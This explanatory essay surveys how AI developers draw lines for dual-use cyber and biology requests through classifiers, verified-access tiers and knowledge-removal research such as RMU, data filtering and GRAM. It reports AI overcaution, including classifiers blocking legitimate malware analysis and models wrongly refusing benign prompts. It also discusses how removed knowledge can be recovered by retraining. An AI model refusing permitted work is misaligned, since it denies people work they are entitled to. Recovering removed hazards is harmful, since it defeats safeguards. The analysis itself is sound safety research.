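Malware analysis moved in the opposite direction. In July, Anthropic classed reverse engineering malware, or taking malicious software apart to see how it works, as benign. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and told professionals whose work was being blocked to apply for access. Either Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger, or its classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish people who study malware from people who write it. The second explanation seems more likely, because both groups send the model the same kind of code. A classifier may be unable to apply such a distinction even when it is easy to write into a policy.

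### Finding software flaws

Anthropic wants defenders to be able to search their code for flaws, so it divides vulnerability finding into categories based on what other widely available models can do. Defenders generally gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same information.

How much a hazardous skill helps an attacker can change a lot over time. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic treats help with finding Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, as a real gain for an attacker at the time but no gain now that every scanner detects it.

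This makes sense as a description of risk. If five other models will find a flaw, a refusal from Claude mostly inconveniences the person trying to fix it. But the rule is awkward to apply, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it. A classifier screening a request to scan code can only estimate obscurity from clues such as the code's complexity.

It is also unclear which models count as widely available. Anyone can use OpenAI's Astra, but OpenAI limits Astra's most powerful cyber skills to approved users. If only those users can find a flaw with Astra, Anthropic could reasonably put that flaw on either side of its boundary.

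Developers rarely withdraw a skill they have made public, so the boundary will tend to move only towards permitting more. A developer that cares about total risk would need another limit, such as the fixed baselines in the safety frameworks.

The boundary Anthropic adopted with Fable 5.1, between finding flaws and developing exploits, is easier to apply. A request usually shows which of the two the user wants, and the answer doesn't depend on what other companies' models can do.

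### OpenAI's threat taxonomy

OpenAI also uses fine categories. Astra's monitoring system has the same two stages as GPT-5's. The first stage flags messages for a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model works out which part of a threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if it is high-risk. Running the slower model only on flagged messages lets OpenAI use a more detailed taxonomy than it could apply to all traffic.

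The disadvantage is that messages the fast classifiers miss are never checked against the taxonomy. If the catch rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5's two stages held for the same set of requests, the two together would catch about 80%. Astra's first stage includes more than one kind of classifier and sends a message on if any of them flags it. This should reduce missed messages but give the safety reasoner more messages to review.

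The biology help restricted for ordinary users includes troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Each example combines a subject with a type of help. A student who asks how respiratory viruses spread is asking about the same subject but not for help with an experiment, so the taxonomy should allow the question. OpenAI keeps details that might help attackers in an internal report, so its boundaries are harder for outsiders to check than those in Anthropic's cyber list.

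OpenAI also grades its tests of the model's own refusals, which work separately from the monitor.

| Biology prompts | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use | Safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | Not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Astra gave far fewer unsafe answers, but it wrongly refused twice as many benign prompts, 2.2% compared with 1.1%. Many of the prompts were synthetic or came from attempts to defeat the safeguards, so users won't see these exact rates. Still, grading unsafe answers and wrongful refusals separately shows the tradeoff OpenAI made, which a single combined score would hide.

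The response can also depend on an account's history. The stricter setting for higher-risk accounts blocks most of the dual-use cyber work that Astra's standard setting allows. If an account repeatedly makes worrying requests, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban it. These options let the company act on weak evidence without immediately cutting off someone who may be doing legitimate work.

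### Judging a request by its technical content

Anthropic's cyber list consists of activities, but Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, argue that classifying the activity isn't enough. They compare two nearly identical requests about making a program start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and the other on a Windows computer. Three established frameworks for classifying attacks, including the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, put both requests in the same category. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request riskier, far more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

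The experts developed their five ratings by writing a range of benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rating each one while ignoring its stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of similar requests that seemed to deserve different responses, and revised the ratings until the requests in each pair scored differently.

Each property has four or five levels, which allows 1,600 combinations. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, uses three levels for each property, which still gives 243. A developer then needs a rule for turning the ratings into a decision, and a crude rule ignores most of the detail. The strictest of Linder and colleagues' example rules permits a request only if its risk is low and its benefit to defenders is at least moderate. The experts considered the defensive benefit of both startup requests negligible, so under this rule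 the model would refuse both, and the differences between them would not affect the decision.

Fine ratings also give people more to disagree about. Irregular's experts mostly agreed about how much of an attack a response would carry out. They found it much harder to rate how often legitimate users make a given request, because their experience came from different workplaces. They also disagreed about whether one task called for roughly one to three years of experience or three to ten.

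Suppose two experts agree on each of the five ratings 90% of the time, independently of the others. They would agree on all five for only 59% of requests, but users see only the final decision. Under the strict rule, which uses just two of the ratings, the experts would reach the same decision at least 81% of the time. A developer can therefore use fine ratings to develop and audit its policy while limiting the inconsistency users experience by giving them only a few possible responses.

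Linder and colleagues recommend combining several experts' ratings and using data on real requests to estimate how common they are. They haven't shown how to produce the ratings automatically, which any large AI service would need to do. They also rate each request on its own, which they acknowledge can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts.

The decision to ignore stated purpose makes sense when the purpose is good, because an attacker can invent one. A stated malicious purpose is better evidence, since honest users have little reason to claim one. Anthropic refuses requests with stated malicious intent even from verified users, and this hardly hinders defenders. However, the absence of such a statement is not reassuring.

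The hospital's security team and the intruder will get the same rating if they ask for the same thing, however well a developer rates the content. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest extending their framework with tiered access, which would give more permissive rules to users who have passed stricter checks.

### Matching categories to checks on users

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that the developer and outside experts define categories of content, each with a check that users must pass to get access. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the system classifies a request as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and tells the user which check would unlock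 the answer. If the classification is uncertain, it can generate the answer but log the exchange for closer review.

Wybitul makes a strong argument for using such checks where a developer already refuses requests. Legitimate users are no worse off, because they can either pass the check or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. Safety needn't suffer either if the check deters nearly all attackers.

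Checks are harder to justify for questions that models now answer freely. They would make it harder to build a harmful project out of innocent-looking questions, but they would also inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Confirming a user's identity costs less than $2. But questions about pathogens come disproportionately from people who study or work in biology, so an average over all users understates the inconvenience to them.

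The illustration also shows that a graded system with badly drawn categories could restrict more ordinary science than Anthropic's August classifier does. Wybitul's example of a high-risk question is which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is fairly central to how vaccines work, and an immunology student is unlikely to have a biosafety certificate.

Wybitul presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. In that case, dividing the category more finely wouldn't help, and preventing misuse would depend entirely on the check on the user.

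### Anthropic's access tiers for security work

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered verified security professionals a single level of access. It now has three tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Malware analysis; incident response; checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing; exploit development; offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
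| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals with paid access | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though currently longer | None |

These tiers are finer than the July list, in which Anthropic put bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), exploit development and security tests of industrial control systems in the same high-risk category. Now an independent bug bounty hunter can apply for Defense Access, exploit development requires Red Team Access, and authorised testing of critical infrastructure belongs in the Specialized tier. Once Anthropic could check who its users were, it had a reason to distinguish between kinds of work it had blocked together.

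Higher tiers also require more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, an individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a security company can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly recorded flaw. A smaller testing firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. For Specialized Access, the applicant must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

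Approval initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. An organisation that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own prompts to the model. Approval also doesn't change the safeguards in other fields, so a red team approved to develop exploits still can't use Claude for restricted biology.

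### OpenAI's access tiers for security work

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to get advanced AI to trusted defenders before attackers use similar abilities on a large scale, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on general-purpose models for tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, and supports advanced authorised security tests. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

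For the Astra system card, OpenAI measured how much of several kinds of work the model completed with and without Blue. One was writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration attack that defenders use to confirm a flaw is real.

| Astra's task completion | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-team tasks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue. These results are good evidence that a developer can use one model to open some categories to some users while keeping other categories closed. However, they come from OpenAI's own tests, which did not measure whether the people who get access are trustworthy.

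Blue's benefits also depend on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. On Astra, they get this benefit only within an organisation that also has approval for Red. Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red. The same check therefore gives a user less access as OpenAI's models become more capable. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same restrictions as unverified users. Anthropic is more generous to individuals, because those with Defense Access can use it with Mythos 5.2.

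Approval for Red doesn't include the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval and additional security. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so an approved organisation has to choose which employees or projects get them. It may use them only on systems it owns or has explicit permission to test.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists a Life Sciences Verification Program through which eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it said it had worked with the US government on a programme for access to the model's advanced biology skills and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Cyber professionals could already apply to use less restricted models by then, so biologists had to wait longer for a comparable route.

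Anthropic also checks scientists' credentials to decide who can get a particular subscription plan. *Expanding support for scientists* describes the plan, which is for principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can add the researchers in their labs. When Anthropic announced the plan in August, biology and chemistry researchers were still subject to the company's restrictions, so proving that they ran a laboratory did not get them help with its more sensitive work.

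OpenAI limits its main biology programme to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites them to describe themselves and what they plan to do. Those that pass vetting can use OpenAI's general-purpose models for legitimate work in the life sciences. They also get some dual-use help that the company withholds from the public, such as with developing treatments and diagnostic tests. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the categories it considers most dangerous.

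OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind* describes a specialised model for life-science research, with its own approval process for organisations that want to build it into their software. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers this access free for defensive work, including disease surveillance, the development of medical countermeasures and epidemiological modelling. Epidemiological modelling is close to the work that Fable 5's classifier interrupted at the Institute for Disease Modeling. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI says it sponsors such projects because it wants advanced AI to give an advantage to the people who build society's defences.

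A programme like this one starts from a beneficial use and looks for people to give the skill to, whereas most dual-use safeguards start from a dangerous skill and try to exclude attackers. Finding these people is easier when relatively few organisations do the work. The programme does less for a scientist whose research is valuable but has no obvious connection to defence.

### Who gets left out

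Any check that relies on institutions favours people who belong to one. An independent researcher may be as skilled and trustworthy as someone at a large company, but individuals can't apply for the higher cyber tiers at either developer. Wybitul warns that certificates that aren't available everywhere could exclude legitimate researchers in some countries, and suggests that developers approve these researchers manually until they can arrange something better.

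Nationality and location can matter even for a well-documented applicant. Anthropic says it might reject an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates or the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI restricts access for entities and jurisdictions it considers high-risk. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could force a local security company to hand over its account. But the rules also exclude honest defenders in those places, who may face the same attackers as defenders elsewhere but have weaker tools.

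Defenders of graded access can reply that the people it excludes are no worse off, because a single boundary would have blocked them too. This is true only if the public boundary stays where it was. A developer that can serve its most important professional customers through a special programme has less reason to loosen restrictions on everyone else, and may find it easier to add new ones.

Selective access can also affect competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. If Anthropic approves one security firm and rejects its rival, the rival may lose customers however good its staff are. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.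 Published criteria reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic's criteria for red teams are quite specific, but the company still decides whether an applicant meets them.

An organization can sometimes benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners, such as security companies, that use its restricted models on behalf of their customers without giving those customers access. A small hospital could get its network tested this way without going through verification. But it would have to pay one of the approved companies, which adds to the advantage those companies already have.

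### When a verified user is the threat

Passports and certificates can help verify a user's identity and skills, but not their intentions. An employee of an approved company could misuse its access, and an outsider could steal an employee's account. OpenAI's planning for Astra includes both dangers, which it lists as use outside the approved scope and compromised accounts.

The invented example from the first section had 4,980 professionals and 5 disguised attackers. Suppose the developer introduces a check that 90% of the professionals and one of the attackers pass.

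| Who may make dual-use requests | Professionals served | Attackers served |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Verified users | 4,482 | 1 |
| Everyone | 4,980 | 5 |

Verification keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the danger, but it is still riskier than blocking everyone. The one attacker who gets through may be the most capable of the five, since passing the check takes planning, money or a real career in the field. Stopping 80% of attackers may therefore prevent less than 80% of the harm.

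Developers therefore keep some restrictions in place after approval and try to make misuse easier to notice. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication even for Defense Access, and the higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. If a Red Team or Specialized customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Individuals who want to use Daybreak Blue must turn on additional account security. Measures like these are better at stopping account thieves than at stopping dishonest employees, who would pass the same login checks as their colleagues.

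Developers depend more on monitoring and deterrence to deal with dishonest employees. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. As Wybitul notes, connecting requests to real identities helps investigators after an incident and may discourage people from misusing their access, but it also risks surveillance and leaks. Those risks are considerable for security firms, whose requests may reveal unpatched flaws in their own systems.

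A record of who used a model is less useful when the harm can't be reversed by the time someone reads it. If a verified penetration tester breaks into a company's network without permission, the developer can close the account, the police can identify the tester, and the company can usually repair at least some of the damage. If a verified virologist used a model to help start an epidemic, closing the account and identifying the virologist would not stop the disease from spreading. Trusted access is therefore a better substitute for restrictions in most cyber work than in the most dangerous parts of biology, where a developer would need much more confidence in each person it approved.

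## Whether a dangerous skill can be separated from useful ones

Checks on users control who gets past a model's safeguards, but they leave the restricted skill in the model. A developer could instead give the public a model that lacks the skill, so that an attacker who got around every safeguard would gain little. How much useful knowledge that model would also lose depends on how a neural network stores what it learns. A developer could remove a narrow category with little other loss if the network stores knowledge about weapons separately from the virology behind vaccines. But if the two overlap heavily, any removal that works will also remove useful knowledge, however carefully the developer defines the category.

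The case for narrow definitions is therefore stronger if a dangerous skill can be removed from a model without damaging closely related useful ones. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by removing one category of knowledge from a model and measuring what else it loses.

### Unlearning with RMU

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called RMU together with their WMDP questions. RMU trains a finished model further on two collections of text, one hazardous and one harmless. On the hazardous text, it pushes the numbers the model computes towards a large random pattern that the rest of the network can't use. On the harmless text, it keeps those numbers close to their original values.

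The labels were fairly specific. For biology, the hazardous collection was the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content, and kept only those scoring at least 9. They then tested three open models on WMDP and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

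| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
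| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU barely lowered the three models' overall MMLU scores, but it appears to have removed useful knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. Afterwards, two of the models did no better than guessing on introductory virology, and all three had lost much of what they knew about computer security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much".

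An average over 57 subjects can hide a loss like this. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower its overall score by only about 0.8 points. A developer who reported only the overall score could say that unlearning had barely affected the model, even though the model would be useless to a virology student.

The models kept most of their knowledge of college biology and computer science, so the damage was mostly to knowledge close to the target. Li and colleagues hadn't tried to remove chemistry knowledge, and the models' WMDP chemistry scores fell by at most 3.2 points.

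Part of the problem may have been that the harmless collection came from Wikipedia and gave RMU little information about which biology to protect. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers for this purpose, leaving out the hazardous topics. They found that RMU worked better without these papers, because training on such similar material tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove. This suggests that fine categories may be hard to enforce, at least with this method.

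RMU may also have mostly hidden knowledge instead of removing it. When Li and colleagues trained a model further on the cybersecurity collection, its WMDP score recovered.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering avoids having to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried this with information about CBRN weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

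The researchers used a single label, "harmful", for all four kinds of weapon and did not subdivide everything else. At the threshold they chose, the model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, did not drop significantly.

This is a good result for filtering, but only modest evidence that hazardous knowledge can be cleanly separated from useful knowledge. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in harmless chemistry and biology.

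They also found that a classifier can look precise and still be a poor filter. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best in their initial test, working from written rules about CBRN content. But when they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter no longer reduced the WMDP score.

The initial test used artificial documents. The harmful ones contained answers to WMDP questions and the harmless ones contained answers to MMLU science questions, so the classifier only had to distinguish weapons-related science from textbook science. Real documents include a lot of material that falls between the two. Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define through simple instructions, and that a classifier may learn it better from labelled examples.

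*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions, and they removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

In a shorter final training stage with more scientific text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding a classifier, which restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless, reduced this to 4.96%. The finer rule therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords flagged.

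Even the finer rule was not very precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Removing everything it flagged would therefore discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

The filtered models did about as badly as guessing on WMDP's biology questions when they weren't shown the answer options. They also resisted retraining much better than unlearned models, withstanding up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the removed subject. The paper reports no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

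To test knowledge of harmless biology, the researchers used MMLU's high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. That was reasonable for a test of harmless knowledge, but it means the study didn't measure the loss in the subject that RMU had damaged most.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The paper points out that a company running its own model could therefore keep sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. The model could then lack a fairly broad category of facts, and the company could revise the database without retraining the model.

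It is unclear how broadly AI companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies "are incredibly secretive" about this. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model, but that doesn't show how much ordinary virology the filtering also removed.

### Removing medicine but keeping biology

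A filter that works on whole documents can't separate a dangerous paragraph from the harmless article around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens instead. They were following up on evidence that models learn from scattered fragments. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

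The models were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced those tokens.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much less training an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 30 times less with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with the blank marker. For any given drop in performance on medical text, token filtering also harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

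The filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical licensing and entrance exam questions, but showed no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions. They still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore remove some knowledge from a model and also train it to refuse a wider set of requests.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can separate two closely related subjects. Medicine and biology share a lot of vocabulary and many facts, yet the model kept most of its knowledge of biology when medicine was removed. The test was easier than the real problem, though. Before measuring the damage to biology, Rathi and Radford took medical documents and tokens out of the biology text, so the borderline material hardly counted. They also included virology among the medical subjects to remove, so their result doesn't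 show whether a developer could remove one part of virology and keep the rest.

### Confining biology to part of a model

Shilov and colleagues explored an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in which a model learns a subject in a small set of parameters that the developer can delete later.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a small part of the network. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to give each article one label, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved a small group of units for biology. Biology articles could change only the parameters of those units. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles could change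 any parameter. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

They compared this with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

| Method | Biology knowledge lost | Loss in medicine, chemistry and environment | Retraining needed to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Least | Least | 85 million tokens |
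| Strict filter | More | Most | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | Most | In between | 92 million tokens |

For comparison, a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million tokens to recover. SGTM also made the model worse in general, by about as much as cutting its training by 5% or 6% would.

Even the weak filter, which removed no articles labeled medicine, chemistry or environmental science, left the model worse at those subjects than an unfiltered model. Biology articles evidently help a model learn related subjects. Some loss of useful skills may therefore be unavoidable even if every label is correct.

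Some labels are always wrong, and SGTM handles this better than filtering does. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, confining the Spanish to reserved parameters. Even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the part of the model they kept learned no more Spanish than an ordinary model would from 2% of that unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, they also absorbed most of what could be learned from the unlabelled text.

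This could help with a finely defined category, where experts may disagree about many documents. But Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than defensive and offensive virology, so ambiguous documents may not go to the right place as reliably as unlabelled Spanish ones did.

### How GRAM works

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several categories at once. The technology company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for specialised code.

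1. Before training, the researchers add extra neurons to every layer of an ordinary language model. They group these into four modules, one for each category. In a model with 800 million parameters, each module adds about 49 million.
2. When the model trains on general text, the main network learns as usual. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the main network learns to work with or without it.
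3. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module process it together, while the other modules stay off. The virology module learns from the paper, and the main network is usually or partly shielded from it, depending on the settings.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, or leave it on for a trusted laboratory.

With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run produces 16 configurations. A developer would have to train 16 models to get the same choice through filtering.

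Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says in its explanation of step 3 that only the virology module may learn from virology text. But in the experiments on scientific papers, Roland and colleagues let the main network learn from about half of the batches of such text, because complete isolation harms the model's other abilities. In tests on children's stories, a stricter setting removed unwanted topics more thoroughly but left the model worse at everything else, including the topics it was supposed to keep.

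GRAM resembles a 2025 proposal by Wybitul to give each restricted category its own expert module. Under that proposal, the model would switch on a module whenever a question needed it, and the system would then check whether the user had permission. With GRAM, the developer decides in advance which modules each user's model will have.

### What the GRAM experiments found

Roland and colleagues score a model by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.77 means it matches one stopped after 77% of its training. A good method should produce a model that scores close to 1 on text the method is meant to keep and much lower on text it is meant to remove.

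Researchers began with a small model and two million artificial children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They treated four topics, such as alien encounters, as restricted.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
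| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering, while brief retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. The scores for removed topics are still fairly high because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from what it has learned about stories in general.

The researchers then trained the model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each restricted category. GRAM again came close to filtering in what it removed and what it kept. Filtering took five times as much computation because it needed a separate training run for each of the five configurations the researchers compared. The four modules didn't interfere with one another when all were on.

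An alternative that trains small add-ons after the main model is finished did about as well with one category at a time, but worse when the researchers combined several.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. With half of them gone, it scored 0.60 on the removed categories, compared with 0.85 for filtering. As with SGTM, the modules seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects.

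Finally, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three categories. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model on the removed categories, while general performance stayed close to normal. The team suggests that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material. The results are encouraging, although those for the two largest sizes come from a single run each.

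### The limits of GRAM

Five billion parameters is still small, and nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of a frontier model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and is "not sure it ever will".

The scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is a useful but indirect guide to what it can do. A model that predicts virology papers badly will probably be bad at answering virology questions. But someone planning an attack needs a model to be good only at the parts of virology that matter for the attack. An average over all the text could hide the model's skill at those parts, as the overall MMLU score hid the damage to virology under RMU.

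The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens from each removed category. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover some of the knowledge, as with a filtered model.

### Entangled knowledge

Anthropic and Roland et al. both acknowledge that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with useful ones for any method to separate them. Skills can be entangled in more than one way.

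The same fact may serve both harmful and useful work. Suppose that a harmful project depends on ten pieces of knowledge, and vaccine developers need eight of them. An AI developer could stop the project by removing the other two from its model, and vaccine work would be unaffected. If vaccine developers need all ten, removing any of them would also harm vaccine work. Wybitul recognises this second possibility but is still fairly optimistic about dividing fields into such pieces, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

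A model may also work out what it was never taught. Siddiqui and colleagues list this as a limit of data filtering, along with the need to find nearly all of the text that contributes to a skill. In the example with ten pieces, a model that knows the eight shared ones might infer the other two. Better reasoning makes this more likely, so a narrow removal that works on a small model could fail on a frontier model. Roland and colleagues found the opposite trend, but their models were far too small to reason like current ones.

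Entanglement is probably worse for general skills than for facts. A model's ability to find flaws in software must come largely from its understanding of code, which developers want it to have. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the main network learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but none of these experiments tested whether deleting such a module would make a frontier model much worse at finding flaws.

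By contrast, much specialised biology consists of facts and laboratory experience that a model can't easily derive from general knowledge. Removal therefore seems more promising in biology than in cybersecurity. This fits the case for relying more on trusted access in cybersecurity.

### How coarse the tested categories are

The removal experiments used far coarser categories than the classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic's cyber list distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, and its prototype classifier for chemical weapons had about 40 kinds of permitted chemistry. The main GRAM experiment used four categories and labeled each text by the collection it came from.

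| Study | What the researchers removed | Closest subject they tested | Effect on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology and offensive cybersecurity | Introductory virology and computer security | Large losses |
| Chen and colleagues | Information about CBRN weapons | General chemistry and biology | No significant loss |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Text related to biological threats | High-school and college biology | No large loss reported |
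| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | No noticeable loss |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Some loss |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | General text, papers and code | Little loss |

GRAM's virology category consisted of virology papers from a large biomedical library, whether they concerned pandemic pathogens or routine diagnosis. Its cybersecurity category also included papers on networking and operating systems. Virology, nuclear physics and Lisp have very little in common, so it isn't surprising that a model can learn them in separate places. Roland and colleagues didn't report a separate score for the rest of biology, where removing virology would be most likely to hurt performance.

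The experiment with children's stories is the closest thing so far to a test of GRAM with finer categories. Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. Scores on the topics they kept stayed at about 0.9, but scores on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, and to as much as 0.84 after brief retraining. The separation got weaker because each module had less text to learn from.

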